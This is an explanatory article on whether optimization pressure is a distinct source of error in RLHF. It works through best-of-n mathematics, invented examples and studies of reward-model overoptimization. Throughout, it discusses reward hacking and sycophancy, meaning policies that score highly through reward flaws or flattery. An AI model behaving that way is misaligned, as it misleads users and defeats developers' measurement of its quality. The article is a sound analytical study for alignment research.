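# Is optimization pressure a separate source of error in trained AI values?

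## Three accepted sources of error and the effect that may be a fourth

In machine learning, overoptimization happens when further optimization against a measured reward keeps raising that reward while the quality its designers care about falls. It is common in language models trained on human feedback, where developers train one model to predict human judgements and then tune another to score well with it. Researchers call their version of this idea Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control.

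Researchers broadly accept three ways in which training on feedback can give a model the wrong values, meaning the wrong standards of behaviour. The developers may have stated the goal badly, the human judgements may be wrong, or what the model learned may fail to carry over to new cases. Researchers disagree about whether strong optimization is a fourth source of error. Some think it is, others think it only reveals an ordinary error in the reward, and a third group thinks it multiplies whatever error is already there.

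### Three ways to end up with the wrong values

Take a developer who wants an assistant that answers honestly, including when the honest answer is unwelcome.

Specification error means that the stated goal, rule or reward asks for something other than what the developer wanted. Suppose the instructions tell raters to choose whichever answer the user would enjoy more. Raters who follow those instructions exactly will still produce a flattering model. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) gives a driving example. Engineers cannot write "drive safely and comfortably" as a formula, so they train the car to imitate human drivers. Many of those drivers roll past stop signs where the law demands a full stop, so the better the car imitates them, the worse it drives at stop signs. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua point out that a failure like this can persist with no estimation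 error and no optimization error, that is, even with unlimited data and a training run that reaches the best achievable score.

Label error means that the judgements in the training data are wrong, noisy or biased measures of the stated goal. (The broader term data error also covers having too few judgements.) The raters are now told to pick the honest answer but pick the flattering one, perhaps because it feels kinder or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, looked for signs of such raters. They took factual questions in which the user voices a wrong belief, generated 64 responses endorsing the mistake and 64 correcting it, and scored them all with publicly available reward models, the automatic scorers described below. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the endorsing responses scored higher on average.

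That measurement shows a bias in the finished scorers but does not by itself show that the raters caused it. To link the bias to the raters, Shapira and colleagues rely on a proof that assumes unlimited comparison data, and on an earlier finding by Sharma and colleagues that people tend to prefer responses matching the user's beliefs even after controlling for truthfulness. Flattery is only one possible bias, and *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) examines shifts in the rater's own state as another.

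Generalization error means that a model trained on correct data gives wrong answers on cases its training data doesn't cover. Suppose the instructions ask for honesty and the raters always reward it, but all the examples concern cooking and school science. The model is honest about those topics but flatters a user who asks about a medical symptom. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) showed with several deep-learning systems that a model can competently pursue the wrong goal even when the specification is correct. A standard illustration, repeated in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), is a game-playing agent that earns reward if and only if it collects a coin. During training, reaching the end of the level coincided with getting the coin, so the agent learned to go to the end of the level.

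The borders between these sources are less clear than the definitions suggest. A cow detector trained only on cows in grassy fields may fail on a cow standing on sand. Every label in its training set was right, so under the definition above this is generalization error. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua count the choice of training data as part of the proxy, alongside the formula that penalizes mistakes, which brings the same failure closer to specification error. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recognizes two sources of misalignment, specification gaming and goal misgeneralization, and traces both to the specification, which is incorrect in the first case and leaves too much open in the second. The border between specification and label error depends on where the reward comes from. If a program that checks mathematical proofs rewards a bad proof, Shapira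 and colleagues would call that a specification failure, whereas a similar bias in a reward learned from raters reflects the raters' preferences.

*Failure Modes of Learning Reward Models for LLMs and Other Sequence Models* (Pitis, 2023) sorts the failures of learned rewards into three categories similar to those used here: model misspecification, ambiguous preferences and reward misgeneralization. Ambiguous preferences are close to label error, and misgeneralization carries over almost unchanged. Misspecification matches less well, because in its usual statistical sense it means that the assumed form of a model cannot fit the facts, which is a different fault from asking for the wrong thing. The paper also classifies only failures of the scorer, and its abstract describes the work as preliminary. It does not include optimization pressure as a category.

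### From comparisons to a reward model

The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts with a language model that developers have already taught to follow instructions using good examples. They then optimize this model, called the policy, against the reward. The reference policy is the model before this optimization began.

Raters then compare responses. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give an example from PRISM, a public dataset, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. A user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma", while another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions change. The user prefers the longer answer. Developers collect many such choices because people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

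A reward model turns the choices into scores. The common assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that each response y has a hidden score r(y) and that the probability of a rater choosing A over B depends only on the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

A gap of one point means that raters choose A about 73% of the time, and a gap of two points means about 88%. The reward model is typically a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Training adjusts it to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. These probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding ten to every score doesn't change them.

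The finished reward model can score any response, including kinds that no rater saw. Its score is the proxy reward, which training pushes up. The true reward is what the developers want. Nobody can compute it directly, so experimenters often use a larger "gold" reward model in its place.

Training on comparisons therefore needs two successful generalizations. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on deep learning theory, distinguishes the base model's generalization beyond its training data from the reward model's generalization from the compared responses to the optimized policy's responses. It defines a reward-model generalization gap as the difference between how well the reward model predicts preferences on the compared responses and on the policy's responses. Training the policy causes the distribution shift between these two sets of responses.

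### How developers optimize the policy

In best-of-n sampling, the developer draws n responses to each prompt from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. This does not change the policy's parameters.

Reinforcement learning changes the parameters. The policy generates a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm such as Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) makes high-scoring responses slightly more probable. This cycle repeats many times. Developers usually subtract a KL penalty from the reward. The penalty is proportional to how far the policy has moved from the reference policy. Because the small changes accumulate, the policy can eventually give responses that the reference policy would almost never have given.

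Optimization pressure is how strongly either procedure selects or trains for a high proxy reward. Researchers measure it in samples, in training steps or in KL divergence. To compute the KL divergence, take a response y from the optimized policy π, divide its probability under π by its probability under the reference policy, take the natural logarithm, and average over π's responses:

KL = average over y drawn from π of log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

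The unit is the nat, and zero means that the two policies are identical.

For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n−1)/n. To derive this, let u be the share of possible responses with a lower proxy reward than a given one. For a random response, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n, u has density n·u^(n−1), because the other n−1 draws must all score lower. That density is also the ratio of a response's probability under best-of-n to its probability under the original policy, so the divergence is the average of log n + (n−1)·log u over selected responses. The average of log u over those responses is −1/n, which gives the formula.

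The derivation assumes that no response turns up twice. Many papers had used the expression as an exact value, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is an upper bound. If a model can give only two equally likely responses, the real divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the expression grows without limit as n increases. The expression is accurate when each response is improbable enough that repeats among the n draws are rare, as one would expect with long texts.

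### A reward model that is right 99.8% of the time

An invented example shows what optimization can do to a good reward model. Suppose that 99.9% of the reference policy's responses are ordinary, with a true reward and proxy reward that are the same number, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The remaining 0.1% are lavish, false reassurances, which the reward model scores at +5 although their true reward is −5.

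The reward model does very well on the usual test, which is ranking random pairs of responses. Two randomly drawn responses are both ordinary with probability 0.999² = 0.998001, and the reward model orders such pairs correctly because it has their exact true rewards. It therefore ranks at least 99.8% of random pairs correctly, and a developer who checked 1,000 pairs would expect at most about two mistakes.

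Now apply best-of-n. The chance that all n responses are ordinary is 0.999ⁿ, and in that event the developer gets the largest of n standard normal draws, whose expected value we can call mₙ. Otherwise at least one false reassurance is in the pool and wins with its +5. (An ordinary response beats +5 about once in 3.5 million draws, which is rare enough to ignore.) So

expected true reward = 0.999ⁿ · mₙ − 5 · (1 − 0.999ⁿ)

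For n = 1,000, 0.999ⁿ is 0.3677 and mₙ is 3.241. The ordinary responses contribute 0.3677 × 3.241 = 1.19, the false reassurances contribute −5 × 0.6323 = −3.16, and the sum is −1.97. The same calculation fills in the rest:

| n | Chance of a false reassurance in the pool | KL by the formula (nats) | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0 | 0.005 | −0.005 |
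| 16 | 1.6% | 1.84 | 1.82 | 1.66 |
| 50 | 4.9% | 2.93 | 2.38 | 1.90 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 3.62 | 2.74 | 1.79 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 5.91 | 4.35 | −1.97 |

The proxy reward rises with n throughout the table. The true reward peaks a little above n = 50 and drops below zero between 400 and 500, after which the developer would do better to use the first response sampled. The KL formula is a good approximation here, though it slightly overstates the divergence at n = 1,000 because the false reassurances all tie at +5. The tighter expression from Beirami and colleagues gives 5.88 nats.

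Average accuracy is misleading here because best-of-n selects the responses with the highest proxy reward. The proxy reward exceeds the true reward by an average of 0.01 points across all responses, but by 6.3 points across those that best-of-1,000 selects. Liu and colleagues make the general point that the error that matters is at the response the optimizer picks, where a reward model can be badly wrong even if it fits the observed comparisons well.

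In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is likely to be the one who most overestimated the item. They call the point where the true reward starts to fall the hacking threshold. Reward hacking, or exploitation, means earning proxy reward through a flaw in the reward. They also prove that, under best-of-n, the curve of a bounded true reward either runs in one direction throughout or turns exactly once. The theorem's title, "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", slightly overstates the result, since steady improvement is one of the four patterns it allows.

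The numbers in the table are invented, but Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the same rise and fall with trained reward models in 2023. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites an experiment by Dubois and colleagues with 25% label noise, about the rate of disagreement in real preference data, in which best-of-n made results worse beyond n = 16. The downturn came sooner with this noise, which is spread over a quarter of the labels, than with one rare blind spot. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) contains a two-point example in which RLHF lowers the true acceptance rate although the reward looked predictive in training. The fall does not always happen. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) uses extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, to work out when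 best-of-n keeps improving and when it ends in reward hacking, and its test datasets include both kinds.

### What would make optimization a separate source

The error in the n = 1,000 case could lie in the reward, since correcting the scores of the false reassurances raises the expected true reward from −1.97 to about 3.24 with n unchanged. It could lie in the choice of n, since drawing 50 responses with the same flawed reward gives an expected true reward of 1.90. Or it could lie in both, since the flaw does no harm at n = 1, where no selection takes place, and a large n does no harm when the reward is right.

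Textbooks do not settle whether optimization pressure is a separate source of error. Lambert, in the online book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting, which is a failure to generalize to new examples, and attributes overoptimization to an imperfect metric. *From Approximation to Emergence* presents reward hacking as distribution shift, a kind of generalization error, because optimization queries the reward model where preference data are sparse. Lambert also says that which training errors cause these failures is an open research question, and lists optimization error as a candidate. In learning theory, however, optimization error means falling short of the best achievable score, whereas the problem for the developer who draws 1,000 responses is scoring too well.

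Whether optimization pressure is a separate source of error may depend on what "separate" means. Three tests cover the main senses, and a candidate can pass one and fail another. Label error is an example of a source that passes.

1. The source can produce error alone, with every other source absent. Raters who prefer flattery will spoil a model even if the instructions are right and the model generalizes perfectly from what they teach it.
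2. An experimenter can vary the source alone. A developer can swap one group of raters for another while keeping the instructions, the prompts and the training procedure as they were, and can then watch what happens to the model.
3. The source has its own repair, one that works without correcting anything else. Better-trained raters remove label error and leave a badly written instruction exactly as bad as before.

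## The case for counting optimization as its own source

Two kinds of evidence favour treating optimization pressure as a separate source of error. Several researchers list optimization separately when they describe what goes wrong in RLHF. More importantly, OpenAI researchers showed in 2022 that a policy can get worse when only the amount of optimization changes.

### Lists of errors that include optimization

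*Over Optimization*, a chapter of Lambert's online book, names three possible causes of the failures people see in chat models. Approximation error means the reward model cannot fit people's preferences perfectly. Estimation error means the reward model overfits the comparisons in its training set. Optimization error arises later, while the language model trains against the finished reward. Lambert leaves open which of them is to blame, a question that only makes sense if they are distinct.

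Lambert credits the list to John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who gave an invited talk at the machine learning conference ICML in 2023. The attribution rests on Lambert's word. The public abstract of the talk, *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback* (2023), describes RLHF as a series of approximations, each of which can move the result further from what the developers wanted, but it does not list the errors. Lambert wrote about the talk at the time in *Specifying objectives in RLHF*, a post in his newsletter Interconnects, and noted that the conference kept the recording behind a paywall.

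The large survey *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) also treats the policy separately. It divides the problems of RLHF into those that arise in collecting feedback, in fitting the reward model and in training the policy. Policy problems are those that can make the trained policy turn out badly even when the reward model accurately reflects human evaluations.

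Most of the problems under that heading have little to do with excessive optimization, even though the definition seems to make optimization a separate source of error. For example, reinforcement learning is unstable and sensitive to its starting point, which makes it hard to optimize well. A policy can also learn the wrong goal from correct rewards, which is generalization error. Casper and colleagues classify the harm from strong optimization pressure on an imperfect proxy as a problem with the reward model.

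The closest thing to a harm caused by optimization pressure itself is mode collapse, a loss of variety in the policy's responses. Casper and colleagues think it plausible that mode collapse comes partly from the switch to reinforcement learning, which trains the policy to give high-scoring responses with high probability rather than to match the spread of responses in the training data. They add that the loss of variety can be good or bad. It is good, for example, if an assistant that is 90% sure of an answer says "probably" every time rather than "yes" nine times out of ten and "no" the tenth.

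### "Optimization error" has two opposite meanings

The learning-theory meaning of "optimization error", which is optimizing too little, is much older than RLHF. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning* (2007), start from a model's expected loss on new data, E(f), and compare four models:

- f* is the best model possible.
- f*_F is the best model in the family F that the developer has chosen to search.
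- f_n has the lowest loss on the n training examples.
- f̃_n is the model that the training run returns, which usually stops a little short of f_n.

The distance between the returned model and the best possible one then splits into three parts, each averaged over possible training sets:

E(f̃_n) − E(f*) = [E(f*_F) − E(f*)] + [E(f_n) − E(f*_F)] + [E(f̃_n) − E(f_n)]

The three bracketed terms are the approximation error, the estimation error and the optimization error. Optimization error arises because the algorithm stops within some tolerance of the minimum, and more computing time reduces it. Bottou and Bousquet argue that developers should often accept some of this error, because when time is limited, optimizing less precisely lets them process more examples. In their comparison, the stochastic algorithms gave the best results on new data even though they were the worst optimizers.

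In his RLHF course lecture *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, Lambert explains optimization error as the policy training too hard against the reward model. The remedy for this kind of error is to stop training sooner, whereas the remedy for optimization error in Bottou and Bousquet's sense is to train longer.

The older meaning of "optimization error" is still in use. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) defines it as the performance gap between the learned parameters and a stationary point of the training objective. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, also use the older meaning and discuss optimization pressure separately. They mention early stopping as a deliberate cause of optimization error and later recommend it as protection against optimization pressure. The two statements are consistent, since a developer who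 stops early accepts more optimization error to reduce optimization pressure.

The classical formula can describe one kind of excessive training. The model f_n minimizes loss on the training examples, not on new data, so a run that stops early may return a model with a lower expected loss than f_n. If it does, the last bracket is negative. Maier and colleagues write that the bracket is never negative, but that is true only for the loss on the training examples. The estimation error then already includes the harm that further training would do, and this harm is ordinary overfitting.

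Even so, overoptimization does not fit the formula. Every term uses the same loss E, and none covers the possibility that E measures the wrong thing. Lambert's third entry is therefore a new claim about RLHF, under a name already used in learning theory for something else.

### An experiment with perfect labels

The founding experiment is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022; ICML 2023). Measuring overoptimization with human raters would have taken a very large number of judgements, so Gao and colleagues replaced the raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose score they defined as the true reward.

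A policy wrote pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the experimenters always marked the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They produced 100,000 comparisons this way, held back 10% for testing, and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO without a KL penalty, and recorded the gold score, which did not influence the optimization.

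One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a proxy of 12 million parameters, best-of-n selected these answers:

| n | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A sentence about tornadoes | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | A sentence about potholes | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Results for a single prompt are erratic, as the recovery at n = 30,000 shows, but averaged over many prompts, the gold score rises smoothly and then falls. The experiment treats the gold score as true by definition, so the pothole counts as a better answer than the sponge in the table because the gold model scores it higher, even though most people would say the sponge is better.

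Gao and colleagues found that a simple formula fits the gold score for each method. They write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy, and R for the average gold score, with the reference policy's average set to zero:

best-of-n: R(d) = d · (α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β·log d)

The coefficients α and β take different values for the two methods. Dividing each formula by d gives the average gain per unit of distance, which is α − β·d for best-of-n and α − β·log d for reinforcement learning. For best-of-n, α is the gain per unit at the very start, and β is how much the average gain drops with each further unit of distance. For reinforcement learning, α is the gold score at d = 1, where the logarithm is zero, and β is how much the average gain drops each time d grows by a factor of e (about 2.72). Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the second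 formula cannot be right very close to the reference policy, where its slope is infinite.

Under the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). It falls back to zero at d = α/β, which is twice the distance of the peak and so four times its KL divergence. Under the reinforcement learning formula, the gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls back to zero at e times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence.

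The best-of-n formula also predicted new results well. Gao and colleagues chose it after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and then tested it up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. Both coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy reward model. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gain eroded more slowly. In reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for every size, so proxy size affected the results almost entirely through β.

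The experiment's design matters more than its formulas for deciding whether optimization is a separate source of error. There is no specification error, because the gold score is exactly what the experimenters want, and no label error, because every label agrees with the gold score. Some generalization error remains, since each proxy is smaller than the gold model and learned from a limited number of comparisons. Gao and colleagues expect most of the fall in gold score to come from the proxy's failures outside its training distribution. But along any one best-of-n curve, the proxy has the same parameters and the same flaws at n = 10 as at n = 60,000, so the policy at its peak and the policy after the fall differ only in the amount of optimization.

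Lambert complained in 2023 that public research on overoptimization used only simulated reward models. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their simulation is that it could not capture the mismatch between labels and what people really want. They also warn that their results might not carry over to real raters, because reward models tend to be correlated with one another.

An Anthropic experiment described in Lambert's lecture used human preferences. The researchers split their preference data in half, trained a 52-billion-parameter reward model on each half, and optimized a policy against only one of the models. According to Lambert's chapter, gains in that model's score stopped carrying over to the other's at around 150,000 training samples. This is the same kind of divergence with real raters, but the evidence is less clean because human labels contain errors, and any bias the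 two halves share would raise both scores and go unnoticed.

### Larger policies and more data

Gao and colleagues also compared the 1.2-billion-parameter policy with a 6-billion-parameter one, using the same 12-million-parameter proxy for both. They had expected the larger policy to overoptimize substantially faster, but the gold scores of the two policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was also almost the same. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimization. They got similar results with a 3-billion-parameter proxy.

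This modestly supports counting optimization as a separate source of error. If a given amount of KL divergence harms a small policy and one five times larger equally, then optimization pressure seems to have its own effects and is not merely a by-product of the policy's ability. But both policies trained against the same proxy, so the result fits equally well with the view that the proxy alone determines where the peak falls. The comparison also covers only two policy sizes, and Pan and colleagues found in other environments that more capable agents were more likely to hack their rewards.

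The experiments that varied the amount of data are harder to reconcile with this case. With the proxy's size fixed at 12 million parameters, more comparisons led to higher gold scores and less overoptimization. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Above that, they all improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster.

Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on small datasets were limited by too few different comparisons, rather than too few training steps. A reward model that guesses at random has a loss of log 2, about 0.693, on the held-out comparisons. One pass through 2,000 comparisons lowered the loss to 0.686, and four passes lowered it only to 0.684. One pass through 8,000 different comparisons, which takes the same number of steps as those four passes, lowered it to 0.655.

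They also found weak evidence that two reward models with the same held-out loss withstand optimization equally well, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on. If this is right, the quality of a reward model determines how much optimization pressure it can withstand. Someone who counts optimization as a separate source of error can accept this and still point out that the error occurs only if someone applies that pressure.

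Better data reduced overoptimization in a later simulation but did not eliminate it. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) reports an experiment that also used a gold model but retrained the reward model over several rounds. Overoptimization shrank from round to round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds.

### Whether a source has to act alone

The main objection is that optimizing a perfect proxy would not make the true reward fall. If the proxy and the true reward always agree, the response with the highest proxy reward is also the best response, so drawing more samples can only help. On this view, the proxy's errors cause the whole fall in Gao and colleagues' curves.

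A theoretical result strengthens the objection by showing that even an imperfect reward need not produce a fall. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that overoptimization does not occur if the proxy's error is independent of the true reward and has light tails, meaning that very large errors are extremely rare. The reward models it examined did have light tails. It therefore proposes that Gao and colleagues saw a fall because error and true reward were not independent. The responses with the largest errors may, for example, also have had features that the gold model scored badly.

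An example in the same paper shows how much the pattern of errors matters. The error averages zero at every level of quality, but it is large for middling responses and absent for very good and very bad ones. Strong selection then picks middling responses whose errors happened to be large and positive. The outcome is much worse than it would be under the same pressure if the error were independent of quality.

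The reply is that a source of error need not act alone. People count a shortage of data as a source of error, even though Bottou and Bousquet say that estimation error depends on both the number of training examples and the capacity of the family of models. If the family contained only one model, a shortage of data would do no harm, because there would be nothing to choose between.

A flawed reward does no harm at n = 1, so it needs some optimization pressure to do harm, just as pressure needs a flawed reward. If this dependence means that pressure is not a source of error, then a flawed reward is not one either.

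The symmetry is not complete, though. All RLHF involves some optimization, so it is reasonable to treat a little of it as given. Labels that favour flattery will then bias even a choice between two responses. Optimization pressure, by contrast, does harm only if the reward is flawed, and *Catastrophic Goodhart* shows that the flaw must also be of a certain kind.

Mode collapse is a specification error, although it might seem to be a case in which optimization pressure acts alone. Suppose a reward scores every story correctly and the developer wants about half of the doctors in the stories to be women. The policy with the highest average reward produces the top-scoring story every time, so strong optimization destroys the balance even though no individual score is wrong. The error is in the specification because the developer wanted a property of the whole collection of stories but used a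 reward that scores them one at a time.

Optimization pressure therefore fails the test that a separate source must produce error even when every other source is absent. Those who still count it as separate have to argue that the test is too strict, and the example of estimation error gives them a fair argument.

### Changing the pressure and nothing else

Optimization pressure does much better on the test of whether an experimenter can vary it alone. Gao and colleagues did this by raising n while keeping the proxy, the prompts and the policy fixed. Few experiments on label error isolate their variable as well, because a new group of raters may differ from the old one in many ways.

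Measuring how much pressure an experimenter has applied is harder. KL divergence grows roughly with log n in best-of-n, and roughly with the square of the number of steps in reinforcement learning without a penalty. Reinforcement learning takes far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the policy and to make it worse. Gao and colleagues point out that some changes to a policy add KL divergence without affecting either score, while a small, well-chosen change can alter its behaviour a great deal. They conclude that KL divergence should not be used to compare amounts of optimization across methods. The two methods look more alike when optimization is measured by the proxy score, although reinforcement learning then reaches a higher peak gold score. An experimenter can therefore vary the pressure within one method, but has no common unit for comparing pressure between methods.

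Varying only the optimization pressure also does not show that pressure causes error through a separate mechanism. As Casper and colleagues note, training tends to move the policy toward cases where the reward model is inaccurate, so more pressure exposes more of the reward model's generalization error even though the reward model has not changed.

### A repair that leaves the reward as it was

The remaining test is whether a repair can work without correcting anything else, and optimizing less can. Under the best-of-n formula, a developer who stops at d = α/(2β) gets the highest gold score available from that proxy without changing the proxy. In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs, a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. Maier and colleagues want a principled limit on the optimization of general-purpose AI, which developers could impose by stopping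 early with a safety margin or by restricting the model's capacity.

Their argument for a limit also implies that the repair is hard to use. They hold that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, because the true goal can't be expressed mathematically and compared with the proxy. Gao and colleagues could see the peak because they had the gold score. A developer with real users has to estimate the peak from new human judgements or from a second reward model like Anthropic's, and both are imperfect.

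The existing reward also limits how much stopping early can recover. A better proxy raises the height of the peak, α²/(4β). In the earlier example of false reassurances, correcting the reward helped more than reducing n from 1,000 to 50. Stopping early still counts as a repair, because repairs for the accepted sources are also partial.

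## The case that it is an ordinary reward error made visible

Stopping early limits the harm but does not fix the flaw in the reward. Many researchers think this flaw is the real error and that optimization only makes it visible. On this view, Gao and colleagues' falling curves show how bad their proxies already were on responses nobody had checked.

Researchers who take this view disagree about what the flaw is. Some blame generalization, because the reward model has to score responses unlike those it learned from. Others blame noisy data, because choosing the highest-scoring response also favours those overrated by chance. Still others say the reward measured the wrong thing from the start.

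### Generalization: learning from the wrong responses

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, blame overoptimization on distribution shift. The reward model is trained on responses from the reference policy but then scores responses from the current policy, which are distributed differently.

One might expect enough comparisons to solve this. Ackermann and colleagues argue that they would not, because a reward model generally cannot match people's preferences exactly. With unlimited comparisons, it settles on the parameters θ° that best predict preferences between the reference policy's responses. But the developer needs the parameters θ* that best predict preferences between the current policy's responses. If L is the average prediction loss on the current policy's responses, then

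L(θ°) ≥ L(θ*)

This is true by definition, since θ* has the lowest possible loss on those responses. The two sides are equal when training starts and generally differ afterwards. More comparisons from the reference policy only bring the reward model closer to θ°, which is the wrong target. Statisticians call this covariate shift under model misspecification.

An invented example shows how this can produce a rise and fall. Suppose that responses differ only in length, x, and that under the reference policy x is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, in suitable units. The true reward is 2x − x², which is highest at x = 1, but the reward model can only fit a straight line. Suppose also that it is fitted by least squares to unlimited, error-free data on the true reward. Because x is normally distributed, the slope of the best line equals the average slope of the true curve,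 which is 2 under the reference policy. The reward model's score therefore rises with length without limit.

Suppose training raises the average length to m without changing the spread. The average true reward changes by 2m − m², so it peaks at m = 1, returns to its starting level at m = 2 and is 3 points below that level at m = 3, even though no label was wrong and the data never ran out. The KL divergence is m²/2. If d is its square root, the change in average true reward is d · (2√2 − 2d), which has the same form as the curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-n.

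Ackermann and colleagues correct the reward model by importance weighting, which makes some of the old comparisons count more than others. A comparison between responses A and B gets the weight

w = [π(A) / π_ref(A)] · [π(B) / π_ref(B)]

so it counts for more if the current policy is more likely than the reference policy to write that pair. The raters' preference between A and B does not depend on which policy wrote them, so the old labels remain valid and the method needs no new ones. It also needs the reference policy to have some chance of writing anything the current policy might write. Language models meet this condition because they give every possible response a probability above zero.

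In the example, the reweighted line has slope 2 − 2m. It is flat at m = 1, so a policy trained against it would stop at the peak. At m = 2 it slopes down as steeply as the original line sloped up.

However, reweighting quickly reduces the effective sample size. By the usual measure, 10,000 responses are equivalent to about 183 unweighted ones at m = 2 and about one at m = 3. Ackermann and colleagues' bound on the estimation error grows in proportion to the largest weight. With best-of-n, a response can become up to n times more likely, so the weight on a pair of responses can reach n², or a million at n = 1,000.

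The argument also depends on the reward model being unable to represent the true reward exactly. With unlimited data, a reward model that could do so would learn the right scores for every policy. In the example, letting the reward model use x² as well as x removes the fall.

### What the correction achieved in practice

Ackermann and colleagues tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts and on a chatbot task. As in Gao and colleagues' work, a gold reward model supplied the labels, this time for about 278,000 pairs of responses. They retrained the reward model after every 100,000 samples and, from then on, measured the KL penalty from the current policy instead of the reference policy. The table shows how often the gold model scored a policy's response higher than the one in the dataset. Pythia and Qwen are families of openly available language models.

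| Task and model | Reference policy | Standard RL | Corrected, two rounds | Corrected, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 31.6% | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1% | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 27.5% | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 12.5% | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
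| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 39.3% | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

Three rounds of correction added between 9 and 28 percentage points on summaries but only about 3 on the chatbot task. Only the first row is an average over several training runs. When Ackermann and colleagues used GPT-4.1 nano instead of the gold model to label the data and judge the summaries, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

A further test weakens the support these gains give the generalization explanation. In a single run on summaries, standard training won 59.6% of comparisons and three rounds of correction won 71.7%. Changing only the starting point of the KL penalty, while keeping the original reward model, won 67.5%. About two-thirds of the improvement could therefore be had without correcting the reward model.

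The importance weights were also very weak. Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001 to keep a few comparisons from dominating. A pair that the current policy is a million times more likely to write then counts at most 1.4% more than a pair that both policies are equally likely to write. The weights may still matter, because probability ratios for long texts can be far larger than a million. Every setting they tried also did better than standard training.

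The result for the KL penalty also suggests that standard training stopped short of the peak, so the standard policy may not have been overoptimized at all. Moving the penalty's starting point lets the policy travel further from the reference policy, which should have made a policy already past its peak worse. Instead, the policy improved. Ackermann and colleagues did find that a smaller penalty coefficient alone could not match their full method, so correcting the reward model probably helped. But the theory that distribution shift can cause a fall is more convincing than the experimental evidence that it did.

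### Data: choosing the highest score also chooses noise

A reward model trained on too few comparisons, or on inconsistent ones, gives scores that are partly noise. Suppose the proxy reward P is the true reward X plus independent noise Z, where X and Z are normal with mean 0 and have variances a and b, respectively.

To find the expected true reward at a given score, let k = a/(a + b) and consider the quantity X − kP. Its covariance with P is a − k(a + b), which is zero. When normal variables like these are uncorrelated they are also independent, so knowing P reveals nothing about X − kP, whose average is therefore zero at every score. Hence

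E[X | P = p] = k · p

Each extra point of proxy reward brings k points of true reward. If the two variances are equal, k is one half.

With both variances equal to 1, the proxy has a standard deviation of √2. The expected proxy reward under best-of-n is then √2 times the expected largest of n standard normal draws:

| n | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
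| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

The gap keeps growing, but the true reward never falls. Gao and colleagues derived the same formula and concluded that noise of this kind could not explain their results on its own, because their gold scores did fall. (Noise with heavy tails can behave differently.)

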